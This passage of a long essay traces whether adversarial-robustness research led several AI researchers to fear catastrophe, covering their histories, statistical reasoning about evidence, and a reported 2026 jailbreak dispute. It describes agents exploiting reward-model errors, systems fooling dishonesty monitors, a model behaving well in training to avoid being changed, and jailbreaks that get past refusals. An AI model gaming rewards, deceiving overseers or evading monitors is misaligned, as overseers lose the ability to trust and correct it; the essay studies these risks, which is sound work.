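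Lowenthal and Loewenstein also describe the psychologist Michael Ross's explanation that people reconstruct an old opinion, rather than retrieve it, by starting from what they think now and adjusting for how much they suppose they have changed. If that is right, recollections can be wrong in either direction, and no standard correction would work. Someone who believes they have always cared about safety may remember an early worry that was faint or absent, which would make the concern seem to predate the robustness work. People with a conversion story may instead exaggerate their earlier indifference and give too much credit to whatever they say converted them.

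A researcher's memory of having joined a group or read a book deserves more trust than their memory of how worried they were. In Grady and colleagues' study, about nine in ten Democrats correctly remembered whether they had backed Clinton in May, even though their memory of how much they had liked her had drifted. *On the "Remembrance of Things Past"* compared what 18-year-olds recalled with records kept since birth, and found the least agreement on matters such as states of mind and family life.

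### What silence is worth

Researchers who left no early statement about catastrophe may not have been worried, or may have kept their worry to themselves. In a hypothetical group of 200 robustness researchers, suppose 100 are privately worried and half of those say nothing in public. The 100 unworried researchers also say nothing, since they have no worry to report. The silent group then contains 50 worried people and 100 unworried ones, so learning that a researcher was silent lowers the probability that they were privately worried from 50% to 33%.

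These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on how many worried people keep quiet. Silence lowers the chance that someone is privately worried only to 47% if nine in ten worried people keep quiet, but to 9% if one in ten does. An incomplete search weakens the inference further. If half of the worried people spoke up but a search finds only 60% of their statements, 20 people who spoke also look silent, and the chance that a seemingly silent person is worried is 41%.

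Archaeologists face the same problem when a dig turns up nothing. In *Inference from absence*, Wallach (2019) calculates how much more likely an empty result is if nobody lived at a site than if somebody did. With an 80% chance of finding any traces that exist, and a 10% chance that an uninhabited site contains stray traces, an empty dig is nearly five times as likely if nobody lived there. With only a 10% chance of finding traces, as may happen with rare fossils, the ratio is 1.1, so an empty result is almost no evidence of absence. The ratio is 2 in the example of the 200 researchers. Wallach considers written history closer to the fossil case, because writers can leave things out for many reasons and documents get lost.

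If a researcher doesn't mention human extinction, the omission would be more telling in an essay on why they chose their field than in a technical paper about image classifiers, where there is little reason to bring it up.

The same reasoning limits what a statement of concern proves when someone takes a frontier-risk job. If 95 in 100 worried recruits would express concern in their announcement, and so would 60 in 100 unworried ones, then hearing it raises even odds only to about 61%. (These figures are illustrative too.)

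### Why a worried researcher might have kept quiet

Krueger was already worried about extinction when starting a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, and recalls "basically laying low" at first, unsure how people would react. When Krueger did speak up, almost everyone responded with mockery or accusations of fear-mongering. An email to Bengio's group set off a thread of 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger, but a search of published papers would not have found any of this.

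This is one person's memory, and the story ends with the doubters changing their minds, so it may overstate the hostility. But some public remarks from those years support it. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about such risks to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Krueger also guessed in the email that even the people who had written a public research agenda on AI risk had deliberately understated its urgency to win wider support.

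Researchers may also have avoided the subject for reasons other than fear of ridicule. Krueger argued in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that after several rounds of failed hype, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. Krueger had assumed that experts must have good reasons not to worry. A newcomer who assumes this has little cause to raise the subject, and the lack of discussion makes it easier for the next newcomer to assume the same.

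According to Krueger, open hostility had mostly given way to polite lack of interest by 2016, when the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a workshop at a major conference made the subject somewhat more respectable. A researcher's silence about AI risk in 2013 is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than silence in 2019. Even in 2023, the Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The center had a reason to present its statement as breaking a silence, but Krueger's experience gives the claim some support.

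### Why eight cases cannot give a rate

Good evidence may settle whether robustness work caused one person's concern without showing how often it does so. If it caused the concern in four of the eight people who moved, and the eight were a random sample of all such people, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be 16% to 84%. The real uncertainty is greater because the eight are neither a random sample nor independent of one another.

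To learn whether robustness work makes people worry about frontier risk, one would have to follow robustness researchers and comparable researchers in other fields from the start, and see how many in each group became concerned. Looking only at people who moved into frontier-risk roles leaves out anyone who became concerned after seeing the same defences broken but stayed in a university post. Some of the 22 landmark authors who did not move may be among them.

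## Who was worried about catastrophe before working on robustness?

Krueger, Steinhardt, Gleave and Hendrycks all seem to have been concerned about advanced AI before they published on robustness, but the evidence for that order is uneven. The evidence for Steinhardt includes a date and a transcript, while the evidence for Hendrycks is largely a remark he made eight years later.

| Person | Earliest dated sign of concern | First known robustness work |
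|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Email to Bengio's group, around 2015 | OOD generalisation, 2020 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Transcript of a debate on AI safety, October 2013 | Distribution shift, 2016 |
| Adam Gleave | Doctorate under Stuart Russell, from 2017 (indirect) | Attacks on game-playing agents, 2019 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Mention of AI safety in a paper, October 2016 | OOD detection, in the same paper |

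### Krueger

Krueger began worrying about AI as an undergraduate, if his memory is right. In *Diary of a Doomer* he recalls that an acquaintance convinced him in 2007 that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history. He came to fear that competition would push people to replace themselves with AI piece by piece, but he thought such AI was probably at least a century away. In late 2012 he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks, saw that deep learning worked, and cut his estimate to a couple of decades. He describes the same turning point in *Facing AI extinction*. AI progress had therefore made his worry urgent about seven years before his work on OOD generalisation appeared.

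Krueger's email to Bengio's group shows, without relying on his memory, that he was worried before he worked on robustness. In it, he also called political change an even bigger priority than research, because countries and companies would take the immediate benefits of powerful AI whatever the long-term risks. His later accounts are less exact. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that ChatGPT came out in 2023, though OpenAI released it in November 2022. An error of that size doesn't change the order of events, because the email came five years before the paper.

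It is harder to say why Krueger chose OOD generalisation. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *David Krueger*, he wrote that he got into AI because he was worried, particularly about existential risk, and that the main goal of his work was to reduce that risk. But he wrote this as a professor at Cambridge, after *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (where "risk" is the statistical term for average error) had come out. The paper's method would also interest someone with a more ordinary concern, such as whether a model will work in a new hospital, so worry about extinction may or may not have led him to robustness.

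He also wrote in the profile that technical research was unlikely to be decisive, and his later career fits that view. In 2023 he helped Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce plan its research, and in 2025 he founded Evitable. He asked the Canadian committee for immediate international action to slow or pause AI development, and said on the podcast For Humanity that the world had less than five years to change course.

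### Steinhardt

On October 27, 2013, Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, met the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expected superhuman AI to end in disaster unless researchers first solved some very hard problems. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and now the head of Anthropic, were also there. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky began by saying that he often talked with Steinhardt and Amodei about how bad MIRI's strategy was, so Steinhardt had been thinking about the safety of advanced AI for some time. His interest can't have started with the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks, because Szegedy and colleagues did not post their paper on them until that December.

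But he came as a critic. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI described an AI system that fills the universe with smiling faces because it maximises their number instead of human happiness. According to MIRI's (2014) summary, Steinhardt and Amodei found this whole class of failures implausible. They also expected that people could examine, without too much trouble, the inner workings of an AI system that only answered questions.

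In a January 2014 conversation that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, Steinhardt disagreed with several of MIRI's premises but still thought the problem "really important". He considered it very unlikely that human-level AI was only ten years away. He thought it was reasonable to expect things to turn out either well or badly, but hard to justify great confidence in either. This concern predates his first robustness paper by about three years, but it was closer to an engineer's unease about unreliable software than to an expectation of extinction.

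In the same conversation he advised MIRI to change how it talked to academics. He suggested pointing to badly engineered systems and the need to avoid "unacceptable software errors", and leaving out the more controversial claims about self-improving machines. That advice makes his later papers harder to use as evidence of how worried he was, because someone who believes that mild language persuades colleagues will write mildly whether or not they privately fear something worse.

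The best-known of those papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), follows the advice closely. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and their colleagues defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design. They used an office-cleaning robot as their running example, and said that people could have a useful discussion without extreme scenarios about superintelligence. One of their five problems was distribution shift.

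Steinhardt was more direct in a 2015 essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He separated problems that call for ordinary good engineering from those that call for extra precautions, and he put fragility in the first group. His example was a program that spotted names in text, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 58% on a similar-looking dataset. For the second group, he considered only harm to a large fraction of the world's population. He listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment, systems too opaque for people to control, and "mis-optimization", in which a highly capable AI system pursues too narrow a goal and harms people along the way. He called these risks "individually unlikely but not implausible".

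Mis-optimization is a plainer term for Yudkowsky's smiling-faces failure. In under two years, and before publishing anything on robustness, Steinhardt had gone from finding it implausible to listing it as a reason for precautions. His reason was that an AI system with false beliefs will make wrong predictions and can notice them, but if it has learned the wrong values, its experience may never correct them.

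Jacob Steinhardt's first paper on distribution shift, written with Percy Liang in 2016, was about estimating a model's error on new data without knowing the right answers. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, describes the main assumption as "three-view", meaning that the data must contain three sources of evidence that are independent of one another once the right answer is fixed. A simplified case shows why three are enough to estimate accuracy without labels. Three classifiers answer yes or no, and each is right more often than wrong, equally often for both answers. On the new data, the first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. If a classifier's edge is defined as twice its accuracy, minus 1, then for any pair, twice the agreement rate, minus 1, equals the product of their edges. These products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24.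 The square of the first classifier's edge is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so its edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%.

Kumar also writes that Steinhardt and other "AI researchers and safety advocates" founded a summer programme for gifted teenagers in 2012. The classes on AI risk that Kumar describes took place in 2016 and 2017, so the 2013 transcript is a safer starting point for dating Steinhardt's concern than the programme's founding.

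The link between Steinhardt's concern and his choice of topic is clearest in the 2018 work on provable robustness. When MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked him in January 2014 which safety problems he would steer talented people towards, Steinhardt named more flexible methods of proof and formal specification, which means turning a vague wish about a system into a statement someone can prove. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), he explained that computer scientists could so far prove only simple, low-level properties, such as that a number stays within a range.

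The 2018 paper proved that, for one network that read handwritten digits, no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error rate above 35%. Its stated aim was to end the arms race between attacks and defences, with no mention of catastrophe. But Steinhardt had recommended this kind of work four years earlier as a way to make advanced AI safe, so concern about safety probably influenced the choice of topic.

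Steinhardt has since moved from working on proofs to inspecting AI systems. According to *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), Transluce launched in October 2024 and builds open-source tools for analysing AI systems.

### Gleave

Gleave came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and in which many people consider AI a leading danger. His CV lists a June 2015 article in *The Telegraph* about high earners who give their money away, from a summer when he was interning at a trading firm. That shows an interest in charity but not yet in AI. He worked at a hedge fund until August 2017, then started a doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, who had been publicly warning about AI since 2013. He also won a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, drawn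 at random, decides where all of it goes. *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018) explains how he made that decision.

By then he was working on AI safety. In 2018 he co-wrote three workshop papers on how machines can infer goals from people. In 2018 and 2019 he helped design a course on controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. He also advised people on AI careers for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours during those years. In June 2019 he presented his attacks on game-playing agents at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A CV is written after the fact, but others can check the positions and lectures it lists.

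His fullest early statement of how worried he was is AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), from an interview that August, after the attacks. He was not very alarmed. He put about a 10% chance on safety being as hard as MIRI believed, in which case probably nothing could help, 20% to 30% on the problem being solved by default, and the rest on the range where extra work might help. He said that the usual arguments went from a superintelligent, misaligned system to the death of everyone without filling in the steps. He pointed out that humanity as a whole would be working against such a system and would know a lot about how it worked.

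Gleave put the chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm, without extra safety work, at 60% to 70%, and thought safety work would probably lower it only to 30% or 40%. "Significant risk of harm" is a much looser phrase than "extinction". The record supports a moderate version of the claim that his concern came first. He thought the danger was serious enough to devote a career to before he worked on robustness, though he found many of the arguments for it weak.

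Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI in January 2022. According to FAR.AI's page *Adam Gleave*, he has more recently worked on detecting hidden or deceptive behaviour in the most capable models. He also sits on the board of the evaluator METR, according to Schmidt Sciences' page *Adam Gleave*.

### Hendrycks

Hendrycks's first paper, in June 2016, introduced the GELU, a function that sets how strongly each unit of a neural network responds to its input. Many large language models later used it. The paper was unrelated to safety, but in a 2024 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he said he had wanted to write a paper "before I get into the safety stuff", to show that he could learn the basics. He found the function in the first week of his first internship, decided he could now do that kind of work, and has focused on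 safety ever since. The paper on OOD detection followed in October.

If he remembers correctly, the intention came a few months before the robustness work. He is describing a plan and what he did next, which people tend to remember better than how strongly they once felt. But he was speaking eight years later, as the director of a safety organisation, and the events were so close together that a small error in his memory could reverse their order. "Safety" is also a broad word, and his remark does not mention extinction. The example in the OOD detection paper was medical.

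According to secondary accounts, career advice from a man named Bastian Stern turned Hendrycks towards AI risk early on, but these accounts cite no evidence, so they don't establish when his concern began. A July 2023 *Boston Globe* profile, Scharfenberg's *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*, introduced him as "an evangelical turned computer scientist". That description may reflect his sense of mission, but it doesn't date his concern.

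Hendrycks's papers became more open about catastrophe over six years. In their 2019 paper on noisy, blurred and foggy photographs, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote of "safety-critical applications", a phrase that covers any self-driving car. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues including Carlini and Steinhardt, listed four problems: withstanding hazards (robustness), spotting them (which included OOD detection), steering AI systems, and reducing the dangers of their deployment. Its abstract mentions "high-stakes settings" and new large-scale models, but not extinction. A year later, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika put existential risk in the title of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, and Hendrycks started the Center for AI Safety.

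The papers can't show whether Hendrycks grew more concerned over those years or felt freer to say so. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Krueger told the Canadian committee that researchers had feared for their careers if they discussed extinction. TIME reported that in 2021 Hendrycks predicted on an internet forum that Elon Musk would rejoin "the fight to build safe advanced AI", which suggests he was following the subject more closely than his abstracts implied.

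In May 2023 the center published its statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By TIME's count, more than 500 academics and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Krueger says he initiated it, and The Cognitive Revolution's host credits Hendrycks with organising it. These accounts are compatible, and together they mean that two people known for robustness research were behind one of the best-known public warnings about AI. But the statement is a single sentence that gives no argument, and people could sign it for quite different reasons, so it isn't evidence that anyone's fear of extinction came from adversarial examples.

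Hendrycks became safety adviser to Musk's company xAI the same year, for a one-dollar salary. He still directs the center, according to his undated TIME author page.

### From a fooled classifier to a catastrophe

A serious argument connects adversarial examples to loss of control. Nobody can write down everything people want from an AI system, so developers train one model, often called a reward model, to predict which results people would approve of. They then train a second system, the agent, to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model will be wrong about some results, and because the agent searches for high scores, it also searches, in effect, for those errors.

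Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets a higher score from the reward model than any good plan. An agent that considers $N$ random plans and picks the highest-scoring one will pick a harmful plan with probability

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

where $p$ is 1/10,000. An agent that considers ten plans goes wrong 0.1% of the time. One that considers 10,000 goes wrong 63% of the time, and at 100,000 it is almost certain to. The reward model hasn't changed at all, and a tester who checked 1,000 random plans would have a 90% chance of finding no fault in it. A more capable agent makes things worse because it searches better.

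This has the same structure as the min-max objective, except that the agent replaces the human attacker and its possible actions replace the allowed changes to a picture. Amodei and colleagues made the connection in 2016, warning that a reward function learned by a neural network could be vulnerable to adversarial examples. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave it as a reason for people worried about existential risk to work on robustness. They also applied it to monitors, since a detector of dishonest behaviour is of little use if the monitored system can learn to fool it.

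Making the argument without the mathematics, Krueger told the Canadian committee that developers can instil goals in AI systems only approximately, and that a small error might lead a superintelligent system to take the resources people need to survive. His research on how systems behave in unfamiliar conditions suggests another way such harm could arise. With Lauro Langosco and others, he studied an agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level in a video game. When they moved the coin in new levels, the agent could still navigate skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end instead of collecting it.

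In 2019, Gleave told AI Impacts that systems which beat the best human players still failed in surprising ways. He said researchers gave this little attention because the field was "almost obsessed" with flashy results, unlike engineering disciplines where reliability matters more. If that habit lasted until systems were much more powerful, he argued, nobody could count on the field to solve its safety problems in time. His argument was more about researchers than machines, and it doesn't require an agent to exploit anything.

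### What small changes to images leave out

Most research on adversarial examples limits the attacker to changes that a person would barely notice. An agent looking for a high score has no such limit. In the linear digit classifier from earlier, the picture of a 7 scores −1 and is provably safe against every change smaller than 0.005 per pixel. If half of the classifier's 10,000 weights are positive, a picture with those 5,000 pixels white and the rest black scores 5,000 × 0.02 = 100. It looks like static, but the classifier outputs "3" with a score 100 times as far from zero as the 7's. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover pictures far from the original, which is where an unrestricted search would end up.

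So a solution to the small-change problem would not secure a reward model. Steinhardt partly anticipated this objection in his 2014 conversation with MIRI. He argued that researchers make more progress when they turn a very hard problem into a series of increasingly difficult ones, from existing systems to those of a few decades later. This is the best case for a worried researcher to study small image changes. Its main weakness, which he acknowledged, is that the work useful on the easier problems might be "of an entirely different character" from what the harder ones required.

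Other experiments have tested the argument more directly. At OpenAI in 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models against a learned reward model and checked the results with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. The larger model's scores rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued, as the argument predicts. Gleave, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Amateurs could beat this opponent, but it had found positions that KataGo badly misjudged. It made only legal moves and was not restricted to small changes. In 2024 the group tried three kinds of defence, and newly trained opponents beat all of them.

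These results counter the complaint that such failures happen only with imperceptible changes to pictures. They are also evidence against the hope that a system will become robust automatically once it is capable enough. They don't show that such failures could cause extinction, because KataGo's mistakes only lost it a game and a badly optimised language model only writes worse text. A catastrophe would also require the system to have a lot of power and people to fail to stop it. Brittleness may even help people stop a hostile system, since one they can fool is easier to defeat than a robust one.

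### Did robustness still change what they worried about?

Robustness research can still teach someone who was already worried how things might go wrong, and there is some direct evidence that it did so for Gleave. When AI Impacts asked him whether work on AI risk was worthwhile, one of the first things he brought up was the failures of game-playing agents, which he had published on three months earlier. But he said he would become more pessimistic if he saw proof that systems can develop hidden aims of their own, more signs of an arms race, a major accident, or better arguments, and he did not mention further broken classifiers. Robustness research gave him a reason to distrust the field's habits, but his estimate of the danger depended mainly on other things.

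Steinhardt changed his mind more than the others. In 2013 he stressed how robust statistical methods could be, but by 2015 he was stressing how badly they failed when the data changed. These views are compatible, since methods that can be made robust may still usually fail. Other people's research on distribution shift may have contributed to the change in emphasis, since the essay's example came from a 2006 paper by Hal Daumé and Daniel Marcu.

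The second step came much later and was prompted instead by AI progress. In *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, published ten months before ChatGPT, Steinhardt (2022) took seriously a thought experiment about a system that behaves well in training only to avoid being changed. He wrote that he was usually sceptical of such stories at first, but became somewhat less so when he reflected on how larger models had gained abilities nobody had planned. When he later explained why he cared about existential safety, in Future of Life Institute's *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, he started from the prospect that AI would overtake people at almost all work.

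Hendrycks's fears in 2023 were even further from his early research. He told TIME that competitive pressure was the largest risk factor, and that an international arms race in military AI would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill most or all of humanity. His early work on noise and fog in photographs could hardly have led him to that estimate. In Future of Life Institute's *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he discussed malicious use, races between companies and armies, unsafe organisations and rogue AI. Robustness is relevant to malicious use and rogue AI, but has little bearing on races or unsafe organisations. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he pointed to the speed of progress, from systems that could barely do arithmetic to a silver medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

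Krueger's worry about competition appears in both the 2015 email and the parliamentary testimony, and the robustness work he did in between barely changed it. He also told the committee that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. This sounds like a lesson from robustness research, where defences had passed their designers' tests and then failed for a decade. But programmers have said the same of ordinary software since around 1970, so Krueger could have learned it without working on robustness.

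## Did attacking AI systems make Nicholas Carlini worry about catastrophe?

Carlini began to worry about catastrophe years after his first robustness work. He had already broken many defences when he first encountered a serious argument for worrying about advanced AI, and he rejected it. He later changed his mind, mainly because language models had become far more capable. He also cites the failure of defences as a reason for concern, but gives it less weight.

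### Broken defences without alarm

Carlini began attacking neural networks in his mid-twenties. rob137 (2026) recounts in *fun toys* that one early project hid commands in white noise, so that voice assistants obeyed them without their owners hearing them. He finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 and joined Google Brain, a research lab that Google later merged into DeepMind. That year he presented *Obfuscated Gradients*. Carlini writes on his home page that the paper showed that most of the defences against adversarial examples at one leading 2018 conference didn't work. By then he had about as much evidence as anyone that people could not make neural networks withstand an attacker.

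In 2019 OpenAI built GPT-2, a language model it was wary of releasing in full, and invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss what such models might lead to. Carlini, who attended as Google's representative, recalls in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) that he thought the model posed no serious risk and wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right about GPT-2 for the wrong reasons. It did no harm because it was not very capable, and the guests who worried about its successors had the better argument.

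Carlini didn't side with OpenAI at that dinner, which suggests that broken defences aren't enough to make someone fear advanced AI. The most likely reason is that a model that can do almost nothing is harmless even if anyone can break it.

This account dates from six years after the dinner, and Carlini's memory of what he went there to argue is stronger evidence than his statement that he "was not worried five years ago". In 2021, within a year or so of the time he describes, he co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, an agenda that treated robustness as a safety problem. A security researcher could endorse that agenda without expecting a catastrophe, but he may have been less indifferent than he remembers.

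### From toys to tools

In March 2025 Carlini said that for years he had seen language models as "fun toys" with no practical use. The programmer Simon Willison has collected dated evidence of his change of mind, much of it from Carlini's time at Google. In February 2024 Carlini published about 100 automated tests based on jobs he had given to language models. In one test, a model must write a program that draws an American flag; the test then runs the program and has a second model identify the flag. That August he wrote that the models had consistently impressed him over the past year by solving harder and harder tasks, and that they made him at least 50% faster at writing code. The estimate is good evidence of what he believed at the time, though people often misjudge their own speed.

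The best evidence that robustness work fed Carlini's concern is a remark that Willison quoted in September 2024, about six months before Carlini left Google. Speaking to people who work on alignment, Carlini said that his own field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on "this one small problem", getting a model to classify an altered image correctly. He told them they had a harder problem "and maybe less time". He was reasoning directly from the failure of image defences to the difficulty of making more capable systems safe. That failure doesn't show how much time they had, which depended on how fast models were improving.

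By March 2025 Carlini thought language models might outdo human experts at most or all economically useful mental work within three to five years. He would have been just as unsurprised if, after five years, they had improved only in ordinary ways. He still suspected that something fundamental would stop their abilities from growing exponentially, though he admitted he had no idea what.

### Why he left Google

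Carlini announced his move to Anthropic on March 5, 2025. He complained that DeepMind's leadership had made security research hard to publish. He believed that researchers should by default share what they learn about the flaws of machine learning, and that scientific papers should contain neither publicity nor lawyers' hedging. He says he spent over twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the founders to junior researchers, and came away fairly confident that they would let him work on safety and publish the results. He also liked that he could leave after two months if the job went badly, whereas a nonprofit would have committed him for two or three years.

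Carlini wrote that the field needed to make a lot of progress soon, or new models would put everyone's safety and security at risk. But he did not expect "full artificial general intelligence" within two or three years, and said he would rethink his plans if it looked possible after a year. Someone with no view on human extinction could have made the same move for most of the same reasons.

His first long public statement of concern, *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, came out twelve days later. He wrote its 10,000 words in the week between the two jobs. The offer therefore came before the statement, as one would expect if an employer had prompted his concern. The September 2024 remark makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because he had spent several months choosing between jobs, and nobody outside his talks with employers knows when they started.

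### How much of his worry depends on attacks?

The essay sets out eight threats, numbered 1 to 7 with a 3.5 in the middle:

- automated cyberattacks and fraud
- mass surveillance
- models doing jobs beyond their abilities
- deliberate attacks on models (number 3.5)
- job losses
- concentration of wealth
- concentration of power
- ordinary people using a model to do enormous harm, for example with an engineered virus

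Most of these harms have the same cause. A model does cheaply, and without objecting, work that used to take many people, some of whom would have refused. Fraud is the simplest case. If, to use invented prices, researching each victim takes $300 of labour and one victim in 100 pays, each success has to bring in more than $30,000 for the fraud to make money, so only rich victims are worth targeting. Carlini notes that models had become 100 times cheaper in three years. If the research cost fell as much, to $3, anyone with more than $300 to lose would be a profitable target, without anyone having to defeat a defence.

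Only threat 3.5 depends entirely on adversarial attacks. Carlini calls it his area of research, and he expects the problem to last for the foreseeable future because defences have improved so little in a decade. His examples are criminals tricking a bank's model into approving bad loans and someone manipulating warehouse robots into destroying the stock. The losses might reach billions of dollars, which is serious but much less severe than mass deaths.

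The last threat is the closest to catastrophe, and it depends partly on attacks. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and people get past the refusals with jailbreaks, which are inputs written for that purpose. But Carlini argues that even a model nobody could jailbreak would be gullible, because it can't distinguish someone who asks about a flaw in a program to repair it from someone who asks in order to exploit it. Without what he learned from adversarial examples, the essay would therefore lose one threat and half of the argument for another.

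Carlini addresses the essay to "Nicholas-in-2019". His argument starts from the premise that language models will become much more capable, and he tells readers who reject that premise that nothing else in the essay will persuade them.

Carlini places "Doom", his term for AI killing everyone or permanently ending human autonomy, at the far end of the same range of risks. He considers it strictly less likely than the eight threats and expects it to come after them, because a system able to kill everyone would need a great deal of skill and independence, and less capable systems would do lesser harm first. He says this argument fails if a system can improve itself from ordinary to superhuman in days or weeks, which he thinks is unlikely.

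Carlini also had a tactical reason to concentrate on lesser harms, since readers find them easier to believe. Steinhardt gave MIRI similar advice in 2014. The essay's brief discussion of extinction is therefore a poor guide to how much Carlini thinks about it, though his plain statement that extinction is less likely is better evidence.

### His verdict on adversarial images

For years Carlini opened his talks with a picture of a cat that a classifier labelled "guacamole" after a few invisible changes to the pixels. At the Conference on Language Models in October 2025, he made fun of this habit and asked whether anyone knew a person who cared about such attacks. In the written version of that talk, *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) says that an adversary who makes such changes is "not something we really had to be that worried about". He doesn't regret the eight years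 he spent on the subject, because the field learned a lot from it.

People rarely say this about a discovery that frightened them. The statement is compatible with the September 2024 remark, since even a harmless attack can show that defence is alarmingly hard. But it is strong evidence that fooling image classifiers did not lead Carlini directly to a fear of catastrophe.

In the talk, his evidence of danger was instead about what models can do. The best score on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry had risen from 55% to 92% in about a year. He warned that questions written to test people may not measure the same skill in a model, but he found such a large improvement hard to dismiss.

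He gave a second example from computer security. Researchers at Berkeley built a test from about a thousand programs with known flaws. At first, the best model found around 13% of the flaws. A newer one found 66% when it had 30 tries at each. The two figures may not be comparable, because extra tries raise any score. Carlini argued that allowing 30 tries is fair here, since an attacker can easily check whether an attempt has worked and needs only one success. A model that finds a given flaw on just 3.5% of independent tries will find it about 66% of the time in 30.

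### What he works on, and what he leaves to others

In the same talk Carlini said that two or three years earlier he had spent almost all his time on adversarial examples and related attacks, such as tampering with training data or copying a model by querying it. He now spent about half his time on risks he would once have classed as "science fiction". He described measuring how well language models can automate hacking, and preventing jailbreaks that might one day help someone make a biological weapon. His subject changed less than the phrase "science fiction" suggests, since both kinds of work concern human attackers, as his earlier research did.

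Misalignment is not on the list. Carlini says he doesn't know how to do effective research on it and encourages people who do to try. He mostly disagrees with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. He finds *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that can end with AI releasing biological weapons, coherent but quite unlikely. But he objects to dismissing such arguments as science fiction, since today's models would have sounded like science fiction five or ten years earlier. He also accepts that a machine better than people at absolutely everything might threaten human existence. His doubts are partly about whether anyone will build one soon, and he told his audience that he couldn't say which way things would go.

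Some of Carlini's colleagues are much more worried. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported one colleague's estimate in September. The closest forecast in Carlini's 2025 essays is about jobs. He gave at least a 10% chance that American unemployment would pass 10% within five years if nobody intervened.

### Claude Mythos and the June 2026 dispute

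In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini had set aside the possibility that models would become superhuman hackers, because it was "pretty obviously bad" and he wanted to show that weaker models were dangerous too. He soon encountered such a model. In February 2026, he was at a wedding in Bali when Anthropic gave its staff access to a new model, Claude Mythos. He opened his laptop between events to see what harm it could do, and the result staggered him, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. By April, he was saying that he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks with Mythos than ever before, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). That month, Anthropic gave a small group of partners access so that they could look for flaws in their own software, but it didn't release the model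 to the public.

Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) cited impressive finds, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, but called the published results "a highlight reel". Anthropic had reported how often outside contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model raised false alarms. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much expert labour each real discovery took.

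In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that people could jailbreak two powerful Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Fortune (2026), the next day the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act and then imposed export controls. Anthropic took both models offline. It considered the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it worked only for some kinds of request. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials planned to meet three of Anthropic's senior technical staff on June 15: Carlini; Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities; and Dave Orr, the head of its Safeguards team. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the models were back by early July, after technical talks led by the Commerce Department.

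Anthropic had good reason to send Carlini, since the government's complaint was about a jailbreak and he had worked with Kolter on automated jailbreaks in 2023. His robustness research made him useful in frontier-risk work, whether or not it changed his beliefs. He had joined Anthropic for one year and was still there fifteen months later.

By November 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page listed a study of how advanced hacking abilities were spreading and a service that searches open-source programs for flaws. It isn't clear how much of this later work is Carlini's.

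### Progress, attacks or an employer?

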